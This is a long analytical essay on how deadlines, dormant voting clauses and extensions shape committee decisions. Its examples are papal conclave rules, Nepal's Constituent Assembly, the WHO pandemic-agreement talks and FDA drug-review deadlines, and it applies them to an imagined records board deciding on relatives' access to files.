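The records board's minutes and earlier drafts would be the best evidence. If they never mention relatives, the assistant can suppose that someone raised the question on Friday afternoon and ask whether the rest of the text suggests an answer that all seven members could accept. If an earlier draft contained a rule about relatives and the members deleted it on Wednesday to secure two votes, the deletion was a concession. Imagining another week would then mean asking those two members to give up that concession and working out what they would want in return.

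## The papal conclave and a voting threshold that fell with time

Under rules from 1996, a candidate for pope needed two-thirds of the votes in a conclave, the closed meeting in which cardinals elect a pope. After about 33 failed ballots, a majority of the cardinals could decide that a majority was enough. In the US Senate, by contrast, ending debate on a bill takes 60 votes however long the debate has lasted. Cardinals elected only one pope under the 1996 rules, and they did it in four ballots, but an imagined conclave can easily last longer.

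### Pressure without a deadline

Pope Clement IV died in Viterbo, north of Rome, in November 1268. The papacy stayed vacant for two years, nine months and two days, according to CSUN's *Sede Vacante*. According to New Advent, the cardinals had split into French and Italian camps, and neither could reach two-thirds or would give way. The town's leaders locked them in the bishop's palace and later cut their food, but more than a year passed before the cardinals agreed to let six of their number choose the pope. The six picked Teobaldo Visconti, who wasn't a cardinal and was in the Holy Land at the time, and he became Gregory X.

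Gregory issued a decree in 1274 to prevent another long vacancy. Daily Catholic's *Second Council of Lyons* (2017) gives the text in English. The cardinals had to live together in one locked room. If they hadn't elected a pope after three days, they got only one dish at dinner and one at supper for the next five days, and after that only bread, wine and water. They received no church income during the vacancy and could do no other business except in an emergency.

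The decree made delay increasingly unpleasant, but it set no deadline and did not change the voting rule. It also had no reversion outcome, because no default pope took office if the cardinals failed to agree. Nobody could gain by delaying an offer until the last minute. A faction could still win by enduring bread and water longer than its opponents, which presumably favoured younger and healthier cardinals.

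The first two elections under the decree, both in 1276, took about one day and nine days. CSUN reports that the second winner, Adrian V, then suspended the decree at the cardinals' request. Several of the next elections were long, and one took more than two years. We'd expect this if the decree's pressure worked, but with so few elections it's hard to separate its effect from that of divisions among the cardinals.

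### The 1996 rule

Paul VI's 1975 rules, reproduced in EWTN's *Romani Pontifici Eligendo*, required two-thirds of the votes plus one. After a long deadlock, the cardinals could switch to a majority vote, hold a run-off between the two leading candidates, or delegate the choice to a small group, as in 1271. But every cardinal had to agree to any of these changes, so anyone who expected to lose by one could block it.

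*Universi Dominici Gregis* (John Paul II, 1996) gave this power to a majority. Its timetable allows four ballots on a full day of voting, with pauses of up to a day for prayer and discussion.

| Stage | Ballots | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| First three days of voting | 12 | 12 |
| After the first pause | 7 | 19 |
| After the second pause | 7 | 26 |
| After the third pause | 7 | 33 |

If the cardinals also vote once on the afternoon they enter the conclave, the total is 34. AsiaNews' *Benedict XVI decides future popes will always be elected by a two-thirds* (2007) puts this point on the thirteenth day. The camerlengo, a cardinal with administrative duties between popes, would then ask the electors how they wanted to proceed, and an absolute majority would decide. They could keep the vote open to anyone or limit it to the two leading candidates. Either way, an absolute majority could now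 elect the pope.

The cardinals couldn't change these rules themselves, even unanimously. John Paul II also abolished delegation, which their predecessors had used to end a deadlock in 1271. He did so partly because he thought it lessened each elector's responsibility. The procedures for an imagined longer conclave are therefore firmer than those for an imagined longer Senate debate, in which senators might change the threshold.

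The cardinals can interpret doubtful points in the rules. The rules set a maximum of 120 electors, but 133 took part in 2025. According to *Romano Pontifici eligendo*, an encyclopedia article on the 1975 rules, the cardinals declared beforehand that all the electors present could vote.

### Why 67 cardinals would only need to wait

With 133 electors, two-thirds is 89 votes and an absolute majority is 67. Suppose 67 cardinals want Cardinal A, the other 66 want Cardinal B, and everyone's second choice is Cardinal C. If the threshold stays at 89 and neither side accepts the other's candidate, neither A nor B can win, but C can, since all 133 cardinals may eventually prefer him to having no pope.

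Now suppose the 1996 rule still applied. A's supporters would know that A could win with 67 votes after the 33rd ballot, so they'd have no reason to accept C on that ballot. The same reasoning applies to every earlier ballot, back to the first. The threshold is officially 89 for all 33 ballots, but in practice a majority controls the election from the start, and C may never become a serious candidate.

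B's supporters can work this out too. If 22 of them decide that resistance is pointless, A wins on an early ballot with 89 votes. To an outsider, that would look like broad agreement reached well before the lower threshold could apply.

This argument assumes that the cardinals hardly mind waiting. A cardinal who only slightly prefers A to C might rather elect C today than wait another ten days for A.

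A bloc of exactly 67 also loses its majority if one member leaves. John Paul II's rules forbid pacts about votes and declare them void, so the members can't bind one another to stay. But a single defection wouldn't elect C, who would need all 66 of B's supporters and 23 of A's to reach 89.

### Benedict XVI's run-off

Benedict XVI (2007), in *De Aliquibus Mutationibus in Normis de Electione Romani Pontificis*, repealed this part of the 1996 rules and restored the two-thirds requirement for every ballot. He wrote that John Paul II had received many weighty petitions to bring back the traditional rule. He didn't mention the incentive to wait, but the change removes that incentive. A's 67 supporters now need 22 more votes however long the conclave lasts, and any 45 cardinals can stop them.

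Benedict also changed what happens after the long series of failed ballots. The cardinals spend a day in prayer and discussion, then choose only between the two who led the previous ballot, neither of whom can vote. Benedict XVI (2013), in *Normas Nonnullas*, kept this run-off and specified that the winner needs at least two-thirds of those present and voting. If both finalists are among the 133 electors, 131 can vote and the winner needs 88 votes. If A had been voting for himself, his bloc drops to 66 and needs 22 more.

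The run-off can also eliminate a compromise candidate. Suppose 50 cardinals prefer A, 45 prefer B and 38 prefer C, who is the second choice of everyone else. C would beat A by 83 votes to 50, and B by 88 to 45. But if everyone votes for their favourite on the last open ballot, C comes third and drops out. Even if all of C's supporters then move to B, B has at most 83 of the 88 votes he needs, and the deadlock continues.

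There was some doubt about what would happen if the run-off failed. According to Inside the Vatican's *February 25, 2013, Monday — New Rules* (2013), a Vatican official had thought that everybody would become eligible again, which would give candidates excluded from the run-off another chance. In the report's own interpretation, the 2013 text keeps the same two names until one of them wins. The other candidates would then be out for good, and an imagined conclave could go on forever choosing between two men whom large minorities reject.

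Cardinals who look ahead have a reason to elect C before this happens. The last open ballot is effectively a deadline for third candidates. A's and B's supporters may settle on C once they see that neither of their favourites can win the run-off. After that ballot, the conclave can no longer elect C if the two names are fixed, so extra time may make a compromise harder to reach.

### What three short conclaves can't show

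The 2005 conclave was the only one held under the 1996 rule. It began on 18 April with 115 electors, as Zenit's *Pope's Advice to the One Elected* (2005) reports, so two-thirds was 77 votes and an absolute majority was 58. The cardinals elected Joseph Ratzinger the next day, according to Fox News' *Pope change rules for papal elections requires two thirds majority of cardinals* (2007). He took the name Benedict XVI and abolished the rule two years later.

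Once Ratzinger had more than 58 votes, his supporters could in theory have waited for the lower threshold. Some observers think this helped him win. Others doubt that he would have accepted the papacy with a bare majority, in which case the threat to wait would not have been credible. The quick result is consistent with both accounts, and also with most of the cardinals having wanted him anyway. The voting record can't settle this because the electors swear secrecy and burn their ballots, and the official tally goes into a sealed envelope that nobody may open without the pope's permission.

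The 2013 conclave took five ballots and the 2025 conclave took four, both with a two-thirds threshold throughout. Cardinals evidently don't need the prospect of majority rule to agree quickly, but this doesn't show whether that prospect affected the choice in 2005. *When cardinals strategize* (2025), which models conclaves as groups of voters who influence one another, suggests that in 2025 the cardinals either didn't vote along strong ideological lines or aligned early, perhaps before the first ballot. If so, we can learn little from that conclave about how a deeply divided one would vote.

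No twentieth-century conclave went beyond 14 ballots, according to *Complex totopapa* (2025), a simulation made before the 2025 election. That is less than half the number needed to trigger the 1996 rule. The simulation can't supply the missing evidence on longer conclaves, because it discarded settings that left more than 1% of conclaves without a result, on the grounds that such conclaves were unrealistically long. This makes sense for predicting the next pope, but it removes the cases most relevant to extended deliberation.

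Benjamini, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The Conclave Process*, do allow for very long conclaves. In their mathematical model, n cardinals vote until one candidate has every vote. Each cardinal's chance of choosing a candidate is proportional to

(the candidate's votes in the previous round)^α.

When α is above 1, leading candidates attract more than their proportionate share of support, and the cardinals agree quickly. If α is above 2 and n is large, whoever leads after the first round almost certainly wins. At α = 1, the typical number of rounds grows in proportion to n. Below 1, it grows at least exponentially, so a large conclave would practically never end.

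The model can't predict a real conclave, because its imaginary cardinals don't plan ahead and need unanimity. It suggests that a modest difference in how readily people follow the leader can determine whether a deliberation is short or has no practical end. When it has no practical end, any special rule for deadlocks would take effect long before a real committee agreed.

### Dormant clauses

The 1996 rule and Benedict's run-off are both *dormant clauses*, provisions that take effect only after a long deadlock. A committee may work for decades without using one. But an imagined deliberation with no time limit will reach the clause unless the members agree first, and members who foresee this may change their votes well before then.

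Suppose the records board had a similar clause, under which changing how staff treat relatives' requests takes five of the seven votes, but only four after ten meetings without a decision. Staff currently refuse these requests, and the first change the board adopts is final. At Friday's meeting, refusal would stay in place because only four members prefer release to refusal, and only two prefer written consent to it. If the deadlock lasts until an eleventh meeting, those four can adopt release.

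The outcome is different if the members anticipate this. Release is the last choice of the three who most want to refuse relatives, so at the tenth meeting they can join the two who favour written consent and pass that rule with five votes. The clause then produces a compromise instead of preventing one, even though it never takes effect. An assistant therefore can't dismiss such a clause just because the imagined board never uses it.

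Whether this clause matters depends on how the assistant treats the time rule. If it keeps Friday's deadline, the clause has no effect. If it extends the deadline, the effect depends on whether the extra time allows more than ten meetings. If it removes the deadline, the members can rely on reaching the lower threshold. If it renews the session, the effect is unclear, because the board's rules may or may not restart the count each time. Cardinals restart their count at the first ballot with each vacancy.

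John Paul II authorised a majority to elect a pope after 33 failed ballots. Those ballots would have taken nearly two weeks of confinement, which gave the cardinals a reason to settle sooner. The board's procedures include the same kind of clause, but an assistant that imagines the ballots without the two weeks applies it to people who have much less reason to avoid it. If the assistant's answer about relatives changes only because the imagined board can get past its tenth meeting, the assistant should probably not present it as what the board would have decided with a little more time.

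## Negotiations that ran past their deadline: Nepal and the pandemic agreement

Committees that miss a deadline and then get more time are the closest thing to a real test of extended deliberation. Nepal's first Constituent Assembly gave itself two extra years to write a constitution and still ended without one. The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) spent an extra year negotiating a pandemic agreement and adopted it, but they postponed its most disputed part and had not settled it by November 2026.

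### Four extensions in Nepal

Nepal's voters elected the assembly in April 2008, two years after the end of a civil war between the state and Maoist rebels. Its 601 members also served as the country's legislature. They had two years to write a constitution and voted to extend the deadline four times, as IDSA's *Nepal* recounts.

| Extension agreed | Extra time | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| May 2010 | One year | May 2011 |
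| May 2011 | Three months | August 2011 |
| August 2011 | Three months | 30 November 2011 |
| November 2011 | Six months | 27 May 2012 |

The parties had to bargain over whether to extend the deadline. KC and Pathak (2011), in *Constituent Assembly Term Extended by Six Months (November 27-December 3)*, report that only one party opposed the last extension, but the others disagreed about its length. The UML, a large communist party, wanted a guarantee that the assembly would complete the peace process and the constitution, and the Nepali Congress backed this demand. A party that can refuse more time can ask for something in return, and an assistant that simply gives an imagined board another week leaves out that bargaining.

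Members had little reason to treat these deadlines as final, since they set the dates and could move them. In May 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that the 2010 extension was unconstitutional, but according to *Nepal: Timeline of the constitution dilemma*, the assembly got three more months. That November, the court allowed one last extension of up to six months. If the assembly missed that deadline, The Hindu reports, its term would end and Nepal would need new elections, a referendum or some other arrangement under the constitution. From then on, the court controlled the deadline and had specified what would happen if the assembly missed it. Even so, Republica's *End to endless extension?*, a Nepali commentary written just before the fourth extension, asked whether it would be the last.

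Within three weeks of the ruling, a subcommittee agreed on a mixed electoral system and a legislature with two chambers, according to *Nepal: Timeline of constitution stasis*. The deadline was still more than five months away, so these weren't last-minute concessions. The ruling may have persuaded members to settle what they could, or they may already have been close to agreement on both questions. IDSA considers the integration of the Maoists' former army the most important achievement of the assembly's four years.

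Members of Nepal's Constituent Assembly never agreed on how to divide the country into states. A commission had proposed 11 states in January 2012, but in May the main parties still disagreed about the number of states, their borders, and whether to base them on a single identity or several (KC and Pathak, 2012, *The Supreme Court stays extension of the Constituent Assembly (May 20-25)*). The government introduced a bill to extend the assembly's term by three months, and the Supreme Court blocked it. Republica reports that the court also summoned the prime minister and his deputy over a claim that introducing the bill was contempt of court. The assembly's term ended on 27 May.

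The bill suggests that some leaders didn't believe the deadline was final even after the court announced it. We don't know what they would have conceded if they had.

### The assembly that finished

After the dissolution, I-CONnect's *Nepal's Constitutional Future* pointed out that the next assembly would face the same question about federalism. Voters elected that assembly in November 2013, under a caretaker government headed by Khil Raj Regmi, the chief justice who had blocked the extension. The election greatly changed the balance between the parties.

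| Party | Elected seats in 2008 (of 575) | Elected seats in 2013 (of 575) |
|---|---|---|
| Maoists | 220 | 80 |
| Nepali Congress | 110 | 196 |
| UML | 103 | 175 |

The Nepali Congress and the UML increased their combined share of the elected seats from 37% to 65%. In April and May 2015, earthquakes killed almost 9,000 people. Leaders of four large parties agreed on the outline of a constitution in June, and the constitution took effect on 20 September.

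The timing suggests that the earthquakes helped bring about the agreement, since they made further delay harder to defend. But the election alone might explain it, because the Maoists and the parties of the southern plains, which had pushed hardest for states based on ethnic identity, had lost most of their seats. We can't separate the effects of the earthquakes, the election and three more years of argument from one country's history.

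The constitution of 2015 is therefore poor evidence of what the first assembly would have adopted if it had got its extra three months in 2012. The deadline failed to make its members agree, but it led to their replacement. If the court had let them continue indefinitely, the Maoists would have kept their 220 seats, and any agreement would probably have given them more of what they wanted. Easterbrook raised this problem of expired terms about Congress, and in Nepal the voters did change their minds about who should decide.

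### An extra year for the pandemic agreement

WHO's member states set up a negotiating body in December 2021 to draft a pandemic agreement in time for the May 2024 session of the World Health Assembly, their annual meeting. The body met nine times without reaching consensus. WHO sent the assembly the draft as it stood at noon on Friday 24 May, with green highlighting for wording that had initial agreement, yellow for wording on which states were converging, and square brackets for disputed wording (WHO, 2024). Even the green text was provisional, because the negotiators worked on the principle that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed".

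The World Health Assembly's *Intergovernmental Negotiating Body* (2024), a decision dated 1 June, gave the negotiating body up to another year and allowed its officers to rotate. Negotiators now had a later deadline, and nothing in the earlier text bound them yet.

WHO members finished negotiating the pandemic agreement in April 2025, after 13 formal rounds, nine of which they extended, according to Down To Earth's *WHO members finalise proposal for pandemic treaty*. Near the end, they talked for more than 24 hours without a break and still couldn't agree on technology transfer, according to *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025). They settled that issue a few days later, and the World Health Assembly adopted the agreement on 20 May.

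| Dispute | Draft of May 2024 | Agreement of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of vaccines, treatments and tests that manufacturers provide through WHO in a pandemic | "At least 20%" or "up to 20%" | A target of 20% |
| The same share in a lesser international emergency | 3–10%, 10–15%, or no commitment | Left to an annex |
| Terms for transferring technology to other producers | Whether to require "voluntary and mutually agreed terms" | "As mutually agreed" |
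| Detailed rules for sharing pathogens | Left to a separate instrument | Left to an annex |

Much of the compromise was available in 2024. Both proposals for a pandemic contained the figure of 20%, and negotiators eventually replaced "at least" and "up to" with "targeting". The phrase "as mutually agreed" was also in the 2024 draft, in a note that quoted WHO's tobacco treaty. Germany tried unsuccessfully to add the word "voluntary" to it, according to Global Policy Forum's *World Health Assembly 2025* (2025). On these two points, the extra year seems to have done more to change what states would accept than to produce new ideas.

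An assistant with the 2024 draft might have guessed both results by looking for wording between the two sides. The same method would have failed for lesser emergencies. The two proposed ranges met at 10%, but states did not settle on that figure and were still arguing about these emergencies in September 2026. The draft contained a warning, since brackets enclosed the entire paragraph because some states didn't want any such commitment. If the records board left drafts, the assistant should check whether members disagreed about what a rule on relatives should contain or about whether to have one.

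The group of states in the talks also changed before the 2025 agreement. In January 2025, the new US administration announced that the United States would leave WHO and stopped taking part in the talks. The United States had been active on technology transfer, and the 2024 draft includes a footnote it proposed on the subject. Its absence might have made the final wording possible, in which case another year of talks with the United States still taking part could have ended differently.

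### The unfinished annex

States were able to adopt the rest of the agreement by leaving the pathogen rules to an annex. But the agreement can't open for signature until the assembly adopts the annex, according to the World Health Assembly's (2025) resolution, and it then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force, according to MyJoyOnline. Under a bracketed sentence in the 2024 draft, the pathogen rules would have come into force no earlier than the agreement, whereas under the 2025 arrangement the agreement can't take effect until states settle those rules. Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), a partisan Canadian report, points out that even the 20% target depends on the annex, which has to define the "participating manufacturers" the target applies to.

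The annex talks resemble a renewed session. A working group began negotiating in July 2025, with the agreement already adopted and a deadline of May 2026. It added a round from 27 April to 1 May, and on the third day of that round most states said they intended to continue for another year (Ramakrishnan, *WHO: IGWG recommends extension of PABS negotiations to WHA79*, 2026). The assembly then moved the deadline to May 2027, with the option of a special session in 2026 (WHO, *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly*, 2026).

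The central dispute is about when companies take on obligations. Many developing countries want companies to sign a binding contract before receiving a pathogen or its genetic sequence. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries favour anonymous access to sequences, which would make it very hard to enforce any promise users make.

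States also disagree about what they agreed to in 2025. *WHA79* (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for an advocacy network sympathetic to developing countries, quotes Pakistan's complaint that some states were trying to "hollow out Article 12", which covers pathogens. The Central African Republic argued that the working group had no mandate to renegotiate that article's principles. Starting from the last session's result doesn't help much if members read that result differently. When the imagined records board meets again, its members may disagree about whether Friday's text already keeps files from relatives.

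More time has also led to new proposals. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes a "federated model" that the Africa Group put forward in July 2026. Countries or regions would keep control of pathogen materials and data, and manufacturers would need both a data agreement with them and a benefit-sharing contract with WHO. Members can use extra time to add options, although an assistant might imagine a longer discussion as gradually narrowing them.

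Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO: WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that a few delegations said in September that states had no reason to rush, given the stakes. Their caution may be sensible, since a badly drafted contract could do lasting harm. Delegates spent part of that round debating whether the definition of a dangerous pathogen should use the word "including" or "comprised of". Most developed countries wanted "including", while many developing countries preferred "comprised of" because it would fix which pathogens the system covers.

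The latest round ended on 13 November 2026 with progress on both access and benefits but no final text. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that states have planned three more rounds for January to March.

WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told delegates that their real deadline was the next pandemic. He was right about the stakes, but nobody knows when that pandemic will come, so it is unlikely to prompt last-minute concessions. Failure also hurts some states more than others. Until the annex exists, developing countries have no guaranteed share of vaccines, while manufacturers may still be able to get some pathogen sequences elsewhere. Cullinan quotes Pakistan's reply to this last point, that availability somewhere is not the same as timely and lawful access.

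### Stopping the clock

A committee can also run late without admitting it. Many American state legislatures must end their session by a fixed date, and bills that haven't passed by then usually die. Members sometimes avoid this by *stopping the clock*, which means carrying on past midnight while the official record still gives the earlier date. In Georgia in 1964, Representative Denmark Groover leaned over the gallery rail and pulled at the chamber's clock to keep it from reaching midnight. Courts in some states won't consider evidence that contradicts the official journal, so a law that members passed at three in the morning counts as passed the day before.

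International councils have used the same fiction for much longer periods. In the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, ministers had until the end of 1961 to agree on a common farm policy. They stopped the clock on 31 December and reached a deal on 14 January. The Community then moved to the next stage of its common market, backdated to 1 January as planned.

Normally, when a session ends, the members must stop talking, their authority lapses, and the reversion outcome takes effect. Stopping the clock lets them keep talking past the deadline without losing their authority or triggering the reversion outcome. An assistant does something very similar when it imagines the records board talking past 18:00 and then treats the result as part of Friday's decision.

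The important difference is that legislators and ministers stop the clock themselves, whereas the assistant stops it for seven people who have gone home. Legislators and ministers usually do it because they think they are close to a deal and would all lose by giving up. They also know that it can't last, since colleagues are waiting and somebody will eventually object. If the minutes show that the board has often finished at 19:00 and dated its decision 18:00, the assistant has some evidence that members regard a short overrun as part of their procedures, which would support imagining another hour of deliberation but hardly another month.

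When negotiators stop the clock, we also can't tell whether the extra time changed the terms. Nobody knows, for example, what the farm ministers would have accepted at 23:59 on 31 December if they had believed midnight was final.

### Which committees get more time

Committees that agree on time don't need an extension, so those that get one tend to have harder disputes. Suppose 100 committees face the same deadline. Eighty finish on time. The other 20 are stuck and get another year, and five of them finish. Only a quarter of the committees with extra time succeed, compared with all of those without it, even though the extra year helps five committees and harms none.

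Cases where members stopped the clock may mislead in the opposite direction. If members stop the clock only when they are nearly finished, a high success rate afterwards partly reflects that timing.

The records board met its deadline, unlike Nepal's first assembly. It is more like the states that adopted the pandemic agreement with a gap in it, though they knew about the gap and the board may never have thought about relatives. If the question of relatives did come up and split the members, another year might only have produced a promise to deal with it later, and the man asking for his sister's file would still have no answer.

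The prospect of an extension can also change what members do before the deadline. Suppose a member rates the harm to her of conceding at 6 and of failing to agree at 10. If the deadline is firm and nobody else will give way, she concedes. If she thinks there is an even chance of an extension that would do her no harm, the expected harm of holding out is only 5, so she waits. She will wait whenever she puts the chance above 40%, as a Nepali politician could reasonably have done after three extensions.

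This is hard to confirm from the outside. The states that planned for another year in April 2026 may have conceded less because they expected an extension, or they may have expected one because they could see that nobody was conceding. Medicines Law & Policy's *World Health Organization Members ask for more time to solve difficult negotiations* (2026) attributes the request to key disagreements that states couldn't resolve by the deadline, which fits both explanations. The South Centre (2026), an organisation of developing countries, claims that the talks could have ended sooner if negotiators had worked from developing countries' proposals, which amounts to saying that agreement would have come faster if the other side had given way.

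An assistant that adds a week to the board's deadline therefore has to decide when the imagined members find out. If they learn at 17:55 on Friday, they have already made whatever concessions they would make under a firm deadline. If they have known since Monday, they may have made none of those concessions and might not have produced even the text the real board adopted on Friday. The states negotiating the annex expected their extension, and Nepal's politicians had good reason to expect most of theirs, so neither case shows much about how a board would act if its extra week came as a surprise.

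## Drug-approval deadlines and committees that use time to learn

Extra time can give a committee new information as well as more chances to bargain, so a deadline may force its members to decide before they know enough. Researchers looked for this effect at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs and has had review deadlines since 1992. They found more safety problems among drugs that the agency approved just before a deadline. But groups without a deadline can also stop too early, and in one model a committee learns so much that it can no longer agree.

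### The review clock

For two decades before 1992, the FDA could take as long as it liked to review a new drug. Critics complained more about how slowly it approved drugs than about which ones it rejected. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies would pay fees that let the agency hire more staff, and in return the agency would decide faster. Congress renewed the arrangement in 1997, 2002 and 2007.

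*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) describes how the system worked in those years. Once a company submitted its application, the FDA had six months to review a *priority* drug, meaning one that treats a disease with no satisfactory therapy or significantly improves on existing products. It had 12 months for other drugs, which the 1997 renewal cut to ten. The agency aimed to meet these deadlines for nine drugs out of ten. No law required it to do so, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, but missing the target could cost it tens of millions of dollars in fees. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

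When the agency missed a deadline, the drug stayed under review and off the market, and the agency bore the penalty. A late drug could no longer count towards the year's target, so reviewers had much less reason to hurry. They could also meet a deadline by rejecting the drug, which often just sent the work back to the company.

### Drugs approved just in time

Carpenter and colleagues studied 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated the chance of approval among drugs still waiting. For priority drugs with a six-month deadline, they report that this chance was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and nearly twelve times as high as in the eighth. Before 1992, the chance was lower in the sixth month than in the fourth or eighth.

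Approvals of standard drugs bunched in the twelfth month while the deadline was 12 months, and in the tenth month after 1997. This is good evidence that the deadline caused the bunching, because the agency getting faster overall wouldn't explain why approvals gathered at each new limit.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved shortly before the deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. This is more worrying than if reviewers had simply stopped putting off decisions they were ready to make, in which case bunching would do no harm. FDA officials disputed the article, and Carpenter returned to the question in 2012 with new co-authors and more years of data.

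The 2012 safety analysis covers 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. It compares those approved in the deadline month or the month before with those approved at any other point in their review. The model adjusts for the disease each drug treats, the year of submission, how new the drug was, and the company's experience.

| What happened after approval | Odds for drugs approved just before the deadline, relative to other drugs |
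|---|---|
| New *black-box* warning (a prominent safety warning on the label) | 3.27 times as high |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 times as high |
| Discontinuation of a dosage form, such as one strength of tablet | 1.54 times as high, but not statistically significant |

Drugs approved just before the deadline also had significantly more safety alerts. If 5% of the other drugs later received a black-box warning, odds 3.27 times as high would mean that about 15% of the drugs approved just before the deadline received one.

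The results were much the same when the researchers added five drugs with incomplete records, and when they changed the length of the window before the deadline. They also found similar results in a matched comparison with drugs approved at the same stage of review before 1992. This comparison helps because a drug approved in month ten may have given reviewers more trouble than one approved in month five.

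Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli continued the dispute in *Time Enough for Safety*, a critical comment on the 2012 analysis. Safety withdrawals are rare, so the largest figure in the table depends on few drugs. Reclassifying a few of those drugs could change the figure a lot, so the direction of the effect seems more trustworthy than its size.

The study includes only approved drugs, so it can't show whether deadlines made the FDA reject good drugs too quickly. A higher rate of safety problems also doesn't prove that the deadlines did more harm than good. Carpenter and colleagues accept that faster access to treatment could outweigh the harm, although they associate the safety problems with tens of thousands of additional hospitalisations, adverse reactions and deaths.

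They suspect that the problem arose in the last stage of review. Data on the FDA's advisory committees suggested that reviewers under time pressure gave too little attention to labels and to plans for managing risks. If so, the deadline mostly shortened the work on evidence the agency already had. Two more months might have produced a better warning label but would rarely have been enough for another clinical trial.

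### What deadlines do to other agencies

Besides setting deadlines, which Gersen and O'Connell examine in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, Congress can control an agency by changing its budget or required procedures. The president can also influence it through appointments. These tools can work badly on a slow agency. For example, cutting its budget as a punishment may leave it with fewer people to do the work.

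Some deadlines cover many decisions at once. In 1988, Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency ten years to re-register 700 pesticide substances, an average of 70 a year. An official who wanted another six months to study one substance would have had to take time from the rest. Anyone who imagines that official with six extra months therefore has to decide whether the other 699 substances get extra time too.

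Researchers disagree about how much deadlines constrain agencies. Carpenter and colleagues quote a textbook that ranks deadlines as Congress's most powerful indirect way to hold agencies to account, but also cite surveys in which officials considered deadlines a weak form of oversight. Varying penalties may explain some of the difference. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can attach penalties to a deadline, and that people harmed by an agency's delay can sue to compel an action the law requires.

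Winning such a lawsuit may not achieve much. When the FDA missed Congress's deadlines for new food-safety rules, it argued that the subject was complex and that it would rather issue the rules in stages than issue bad ones quickly. The court set another deadline, which Open Casebook describes as better than nothing but hardly sufficient. When an agency can miss its deadlines this easily, imagining it with more time may change little, because it would have taken that time anyway.

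### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out a better rule than a fixed deadline for deciding when to stop gathering evidence. It applies to a person who must choose between two options when each new piece of evidence takes time or money. She sets an upper and a lower threshold for her confidence that the first option is right. She chooses that option if her confidence reaches the upper threshold, chooses the other if it falls to the lower one, and otherwise keeps gathering evidence.

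Suppose the records board wants to know whether releasing files to relatives does more good than harm. The members start undecided, at 50%, and can ask staff for independent reports on past cases. Each report points one way or the other and is right 60% of the time, so each report in favour of release multiplies the odds for release by 1.5, and each report against divides them by 1.5. If favourable reports outnumber unfavourable ones by *d*, the odds for release are

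1.5^*d* to 1.

A lead of three reports gives the members 77% confidence, a lead of four gives 84%, and a lead of six gives 92%. With ten reports on each side, they are exactly as unsure as when they began.

In the simplest version of Wald's problem, the two confidence thresholds for making a decision stay the same over time, because the members can't recover what they spent on earlier reports and the value of the next one depends only on how confident they are now. A deadline therefore affects a board that follows this rule only if its confidence is still between the thresholds when time runs out. An extension would make no difference to a board whose first reports all agreed, but it could matter a great deal to one whose reports conflicted.

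### Members with different patience or standards of proof

Two board members can read the same reports and still disagree about when to stop deliberating. One may need 75% confidence before releasing a file, while another needs 90%. One may also be less patient because they have to leave sooner or care less about the result.

In *Does Majority Rule Produce Hasty Decisions?*, Chan and Suen (2012) model committees whose members differ in both ways. They find that under majority rule a single very impatient member can end deliberation almost immediately, even if everyone else wants more evidence.

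In a simple example, three members decide by majority. One is in a great hurry and will vote for whichever option currently looks better. The other two would prefer to wait, but one leans towards release and the other towards refusal. Suppose the evidence now slightly favours release. If the member who leans towards release waits, the next report may favour refusal, and her two colleagues could then adopt it at once. So she votes for release now, while she has the hurried member's support. The member who leans towards refusal has the same reason to rush when the evidence slightly favours refusal.

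A larger required majority makes this less likely, because one impatient member no longer decides the result. Extremely patient members cause less trouble because, unless the rule requires unanimity, the others can stop without them. But larger majorities also tend to make a committee deliberate for too long, so Chan and Suen don't conclude that they are always better. If members differ only in patience or only in the proof they require, most prefer ordinary majority rule.

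The same committee can also have several equilibria. Its members may take their time because they expect the others to, or rush because they expect the others to rush. An assistant that knows their opinions and voting rule may therefore still be unable to tell how long they would have deliberated.

*Sequential Deliberation* (Lizzeri and Yariv, 2010) separates the rule for ending discussion from the rule for choosing an option. If the burden of deliberating is low enough, a jury in the model continues until everyone agrees. The number of votes needed for a verdict then makes no difference, but the number needed to end discussion still affects how long the jury deliberates. A more divided jury takes longer and in some cases reaches a more accurate verdict as a result. An assistant should therefore look for the board's rule on closing a discussion, which is often vaguer than its voting rule.

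### Groups that lower their standards

In *Individual and Collective Information Acquisition* (2022), Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues tested Wald's rule on 254 people in a laboratory at Princeton. Participants guessed which of two equally likely states was true, earning $2 for a correct guess and paying 40 cents for each minute they waited for evidence. The screen showed the current probability of each state, so participants didn't have to calculate it.

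Some participants decided alone. Others worked in groups of three whose members saw the same evidence and received the same payment, and each group needed either two or three matching guesses to finish. In half the treatments, participants could stop whenever they liked, and in the other half they chose the waiting time in advance.

| | Stop at any time: average confidence at the end | Stop at any time: seconds | Time chosen in advance: average confidence at the end | Time chosen in advance: seconds |
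|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 77% | 34 | 75% | 42 |
| Majority groups | 73% | 23 | 74% | 36 |
| Unanimous groups | 82% | 47 | 76% | 40 |
| Theoretical optimum | 81% | 39 | 72% | 30 |

People who could stop at any time needed less confidence to do so the longer they waited. For those deciding alone, an extra minute raised the chance of stopping about as much as 4.5 percentage points of extra confidence. Someone who would have waited for 80% confidence at the start might stop at about 76% a minute later. Later decisions were therefore less accurate on average, even though the evidence was as reliable as before.

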